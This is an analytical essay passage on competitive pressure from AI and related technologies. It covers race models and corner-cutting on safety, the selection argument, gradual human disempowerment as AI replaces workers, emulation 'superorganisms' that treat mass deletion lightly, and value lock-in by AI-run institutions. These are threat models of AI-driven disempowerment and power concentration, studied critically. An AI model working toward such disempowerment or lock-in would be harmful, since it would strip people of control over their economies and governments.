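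A large lead makes an accident less likely in this model, but in Fearon's model it gives rivals a stronger motive for war. The first model also assumes that a leader will use its extra time to improve safety. A country that got ahead by having few rules might not, and the world would then face the risks of both an accident and a war.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that extra teams and greater hostility can raise the risk, particularly when cutting corners matters more than skill. The teams in their model cannot negotiate or check one another's precautions. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses related games and finds that adding dangers shared by all players could create conditions for cooperation. If both governments believe that an accident would ruin them too, each gains when the other slows down to be careful.

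*Racing to the Precipice* finds that the risk of disaster rises when teams know more about each other's skill, because a team that knows its rival is close has to cut corners on safety to stay ahead. Debs and Monteiro, by contrast, find that openness about military investment keeps the peace. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how far rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage answers that speed itself is the danger, because companies are already neglecting safety to keep up.

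An agreement could reduce this conflict by letting inspectors publish what each developer does about safety while saying less about how capable its models are. Some conflict would remain, because a government that fears a sudden attack mainly wants to know about capabilities.

If nuclear deterrence holds, a close race looks more dangerous than one country having a large lead, because an accident can happen without any government choosing to start a war. The large lead would be worse if AI could find nuclear submarines and stop missiles, and other countries would have to act before they knew whether it could.

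## Do permissive societies shape the long run?

A country that goes without a powerful technology for too long may have to accept terms set by other countries. But admitting each technology first doesn't guarantee a country lasting influence, because a threatened government elsewhere can change its rules, as Japan's did after Perry's visits. Competitive pressure would be far stronger if people could copy minds, since groups with different values could then multiply or die out within a few years. A world authority or a binding agreement could end the competition. Some cautious communities, such as the Amish, thrive inside a permissive country that protects them.

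### The selection argument

Societies differ in which technologies they admit. Those that admit more productive ones grow richer, and some of them conquer their neighbours, buy them out or outnumber them. Other societies copy the winners to avoid the same fate. After long enough, most of the world has the winners' habits, whether or not anybody wanted that result. The argument needs five things to be true:

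- societies go on differing in what they admit
- each society's rules last long enough for their effects to add up
- extra growth turns into power over others
- the contest has enough time to run
- no authority above the societies can stop it.

Countries often differ less than the argument implies. If Hanson is right that elites everywhere form the same opinion and regulators follow it, there may be no permissive country to outgrow the rest, as with human cloning.

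Rules also change. Suppose the world contains many societies of both kinds, and the permissive ones grow faster by d a year. Each society also has a yearly chance m of switching to the other kind. The permissive societies' share of world output, p, then settles where their gain from growth equals their net loss from switching:

d × p × (1 − p) = m × (2p − 1)

If no society ever switched between caution and permissiveness, permissive societies would eventually produce almost all output. If permissive societies grew one percentage point faster a year and each society had a 2 percent annual chance of switching, or one switch every 50 years on average, the permissive share of output would settle at about 56 percent. With the same chance of switching, it would settle at about 97 percent if permissive societies doubled their output every year and cautious ones every 15 years. At the growth rates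 of the past two centuries, ordinary changes of government could therefore largely cancel the effect of selection, but they would do little to offset it under explosive growth. Explosive growth would also shorten the time selection takes from centuries to years.

Some technologies turn growth into power more readily than others. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, argue that the most profound military changes have come from general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, rather than from particular weapons such as the aircraft carrier. A country that refuses genetically modified maize gives up little military strength, but one that refuses AI might fall behind in nearly everything an army uses. Nuclear weapons weaken the link between growth and power, because even a poor country that has them can deter conquest.

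No world authority now exists that could stop the contest, so the argument's last condition holds for the time being.

### What does competition reward?

The selection argument is based on a kind of *technological determinism*. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, defines the strong form as the view that technology develops by its own logic and dictates how society changes. Scholars mostly use the term as a criticism, but Allan Dafoe, a political scientist now at Google DeepMind, tried to rescue what was sound in the idea in his 2015 article *On Technological Determinism*.

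Dafoe proposed a mechanism he calls *military-economic adaptationism*. People invent technologies and choose how to use them, but economic and military competition limits which choices can last. He thinks both sides of the old dispute can be right, depending mainly on the scale they look at. A historian who studies one ministry over ten years will find people arguing, bargaining and changing their minds. Across the world and over several centuries, the societies that remain may look much more alike, because competition has removed or changed those that chose otherwise.

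Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Dafoe's mechanism explains why they might have little choice once an armed rival has adopted the invention.

Some evidence supports him. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that leaders adopt technology faster when states compete more strongly, because they fear attack or coercion. They found that, over two centuries, countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among several states than when a few held most of it. So competition can spread a technology without destroying any society, because frightened governments adopt it themselves.

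Adapting can still transform a society. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) gives the example of the samurai after 1868, when conscripted peasants with modern rifles and artillery could defeat the most skilled swordsmen in the world. Japan introduced conscription in 1873, and in 1876 it forbade most samurai to wear swords. The country remained independent, but the samurai lost their position as a hereditary warrior class.

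Japan's recovery also shows a gap in the selection argument. The Meiji government chose which foreign models to follow and built some of the first factories itself, rather than simply leaving people free to adopt what they liked. Japan became more competitive by having steamships and rifles, not by admitting them with few rules. A country that tests a technology for three years and then uses it well may do better than one that admits it at once and has to deal with an accident. China's AI developers compete with American ones despite its approval rules. Competition therefore threatens a country that never finishes its trials more than one that runs them promptly, unless growth is so fast that even a short trial would leave a country too far behind.

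Others doubt that competition narrows the possibilities so much. *No True Scotland*, a newsletter post, collects premodern societies whose technologies diverged in surprising ways, and concludes that more paths were viable than people usually assume. It acknowledges that readers may doubt how relevant these cases are to the modern era. Many of those societies had little contact with one another, and Dafoe's mechanism would be weakest under those conditions. Today a government can watch its rivals' factories by satellite, and their weapons can reach it in half an hour.

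### When a state no longer needs its people

Competition could also change a country from within, even if no rival attacks it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states serve people fairly well because they depend on people. Wages make up about 60 percent of American output, and consumers, who get most of their money from work, account for about 70 percent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, and companies need staff, who can go on strike. If AI does the work, people lose this influence, and votes and laws may not be enough to replace it.

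No AI has to seize power for this to happen. A company that keeps people in charge loses business to one that hands decisions to faster and cheaper software. Parents and firms stop paying for training in jobs that machines will soon do, which makes the machines even more necessary. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that those who resist replacing people will eventually give way to those who do not. By the same reasoning, a government that kept human judges, officials and managers for its citizens' sake would be at a disadvantage to rivals that replaced theirs.

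They distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of a booming economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer afford basic necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Measured growth could be very high in either case.

Carvalho argues that if a country's output and military strength no longer depend on its population, its elites have no reason to pay for public education or a basic income, and may undo the democratic reforms of the twentieth century. He calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks its closest precedent is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. But his scenario partly undermines the selection argument, because he thinks national output could shrink dramatically as people lose their skills and incomes, and the permissive country would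 then not outgrow other countries.

Oil states offer a partial test, since their governments also depend on income that takes few workers to produce. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so such income doesn't always destroy representation. Norway still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals, schools and army, though, while a fully automated state wouldn't need people for any of this work.

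Jedlička objects that in *Gradual Disempowerment* each change strengthens the next and people slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects protest, political conflict and countries that choose differently, and thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause an upheaval before the technology arrives. *Gradual Disempowerment* does consider whether people would notice and organise, but argues that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička's better point is that nobody knows which side would win. Opposition inside a country can make it cautious, but if the selection argument holds, that country then has to survive alongside others where the opposition lost.

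### How copying would speed up selection

Hanson made the emulation version of the argument in 1994. Natural selection has little time to change ordinary people's values, because the world changes so much within a few generations. He cited the Hutterites, a North American religious group that had averaged nine children per family for a century. Such minorities could one day outnumber everyone else, but only after many generations.

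Copying would remove the delay, because a new copy is already an adult with a profession. Suppose one family of copies grows by 10 percent relative to another with each round of reproduction. After 44 rounds, its relative size will have increased about 66 times. That would take 1,100 years with human generations of 25 years, but less than four years with a round of copying every month.

Hanson expected values to change for several reasons. As wages fell, only people willing to work for little would go on making copies. Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people with extreme or flexible values, who would be most likely to repay. Copying also passes on values far more exactly than raising a child does. He thought the families that earned the highest long-term return on their money would prevail. Emulations reluctant to copy themselves would lose ground, as would those that copied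 themselves just for company and could not afford it. The survivors would give up luxuries that did not make them more productive, would seldom want children, and would think of a copy's deletion as something like forgetting a drunken party.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) extends the argument from individuals to countries. It describes a *superorganism*, a group of emulations whose members are each ready to die for its shared aims. For example, an employer could save a copy of a programmer in the first hour of a good morning, when she does her best work, then run a fresh copy for an hour on each new task and delete it afterwards. Shulman thought this could multiply output several times on short jobs. An owner could also teach the same lesson to thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best pupil and delete the rest. Emulations who cared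 about their own survival would refuse, so superorganisms could work more cheaply and outbid them for hardware.

A country could forbid this, but Shulman argued that if superorganisms let its neighbour's economy double every few weeks, the cautious country would have to drop its rules or watch the neighbour gain an overwhelming lead. He also warned that nuclear deterrence, which protects slower-growing countries today, might fail. Suppose a first strike would destroy an enemy completely, but the enemy's retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would find that loss unbearable, but a superorganism could treat it like any other deletion and, if its hardware doubled every month, replace it in a little over three months.

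In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson treated Shulman's paper as another argument that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world, an idea common at the institute that published the paper. Hanson had already doubted in their 2008 debate that copies would stay loyal to one another. Shulman's remedy, deleting copies before they diverge, works for short tasks but less well for jobs that take years of experience. If other AI comes before emulation, a similar contest could arise among AI systems, though developers would have chosen more of the systems' starting values.

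### What competition might remove

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) considers what such a contest might eliminate. In one scenario, emulations hire specialised programs to do their arithmetic, then their writing, and finally their personal decisions. Those who prefer to think for themselves lose out to more efficient rivals. The economy ends up full of clever machinery that is not conscious, so nobody enjoys its wealth. In another scenario, the workers are conscious but do nothing except dull, intense work, because time spent on jokes, music or friendship would put them at a competitive disadvantage.

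Bostrom thinks such things might survive because they show off ability, as a peacock's tail does, but that we can't rely on this. A future employer could have an auditor inspect a mind directly, which would be cheaper than judging its ability from the poetry it writes.

Bostrom argues that nobody should feel confident that evolution leads somewhere good, though he does not claim that either scenario will happen. He describes two ways in which beings who value leisure and love might lose. They might run out of resources and die, or they might survive in undiminished numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing. He regards the second outcome as a disaster too, because others would use up resources that could have supported many more good lives. A reader who cares mainly about how people live, and less about their share of the total, could reasonably find that outcome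 acceptable.

### Could an agreement end the contest?

Bostrom thinks a single country cannot solve this. It could tax outsourced thinking and subsidise minds that enjoy their lives, but countries that cared only about output would grow faster, so selection would continue among countries instead of among individuals. The cautious country might even give up its policy early, because its leaders could foresee that it would fall behind.

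Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution for long, since it would have no rivals to outgrow it. He says it could take forms other than a world government, such as a lasting alliance of leading powers or a moral code that enforces itself. His *What is a Singleton?* adds that one could form if all advanced cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values. Hanson's like-minded elites are a weak version of this, and their agreement has not yet been tested by a technology that would make one country far richer than the rest.

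A treaty could help if each side could check on the other. Shulman suggested that copying, which intensifies the competition, might also make checking easier. Two distrustful governments could form joint inspection teams from copies that each trusted. The inspectors could go anywhere, but they would send only short public messages and regularly be reset to an earlier saved state, so that they could report a violation without taking home military secrets. However, the governments might not trust the computers running the inspectors, as this scheme would require.

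An authority strong enough to end selection could also make its own values permanent. Past regimes changed partly because rulers died and their successors disagreed with them. Shulman pointed out that a state staffed by regularly restored copies would not change in this way, and could uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman extend the point to artificial general intelligence, arguing that AI systems could preserve a detailed set of values without error. They argue that an institution built on such systems, and backed by most of the world's economic and military powers, could pursue those values for millions of years or more. They call this feasible, which is weaker than calling it likely.

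With *lock-in* of this kind, a permissive country could shape the long run without staying ahead for centuries. It would only need to lead in the few years when such an institution first became possible, perhaps by outgrowing the others as Davidson describes. The values it locked in might be ones that continued competition would have removed, for better or worse.

A singleton would make staged admission much easier, because nobody could gain by refusing to wait for the results. It would also make mistakes harder to find. If the only government in the world banned something useful, no neighbour could show that it was safe. A cautious singleton would therefore need to let some regions try what others did not, and its founding rules would need to include a way to change them.

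### What the Amish depend on

The Amish are Christians in North America who travel by horse and buggy and limit their use of modern technology. Each congregation sets its own rules. Often a few members start using a device while the others watch how it affects family and church life, and the congregation may later accept, restrict or forbid it. In Pennsylvania's Lancaster County, some families installed telephones in the early 1900s. Their churches banned phones from the home around 1910 but later accepted shared ones in small sheds outside. This resembles staged admission, though the test is whether a device weakens the community, and safety is only part of that.

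The Amish population is growing fast. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates it at 421,200 in June 2026, up 32 percent since 2017, with 3,285 congregations in 33 American states and three Canadian provinces. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 percent of the children join the church as adults. Elizabethtown College says the population doubles about every 20 years, but at the latest year's growth rate of about 2.5 percent, doubling would take 28 years.

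The Amish are reproducing faster than their more permissive neighbours. Among people who have children, selection can favour a cautious society over a richer one if it has large families and its children stay in it. But the Amish have not gained power by growing. They are about one in 800 Americans and refuse to serve in the army.

Amish communities depend on outsiders for their survival. The United States defends the land they farm. In 1965 Congress let self-employed Amish people opt out of Social Security, and in 1972 the Supreme Court ruled in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* that Wisconsin could not make Amish children attend school after the eighth grade. Amish businesses sell to outsiders, and Amish patients use ordinary hospitals. Families who dislike one state's rules can move to another. Elizabethtown College lists suitable governments and fertile, reasonably priced land among the reasons for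 founding new settlements.

The Amish began in Europe but did not last there. Many emigrated, and others gradually joined Mennonite churches. The last European congregation, at Ixheim in Germany, merged with a Mennonite one in 1937. The Amish way of life thus needed cheap land and a government willing to leave them alone, as well as internal discipline.

A cautious country could try to live as the Amish do, under a stronger power's protection. The protector would have to remain willing, and it would give up much less by tolerating a small farming community than by tolerating a large country with minerals or chip factories that it wants. The Amish can also go to court and vote, which a foreign country under American protection could not do.

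Explosive growth would test even this arrangement. The Amish population doubles every 20 years. An economy that doubled every year would grow about a millionfold in that time, if it could sustain that pace. The Amish could continue much as before while their share of the country's wealth fell almost to zero, which is the milder of Bostrom's two ways of losing. But if building robot factories and power plants drove up the price of land, young families could no longer buy farms. They would need a government that reserved land for people whose work was no longer needed.
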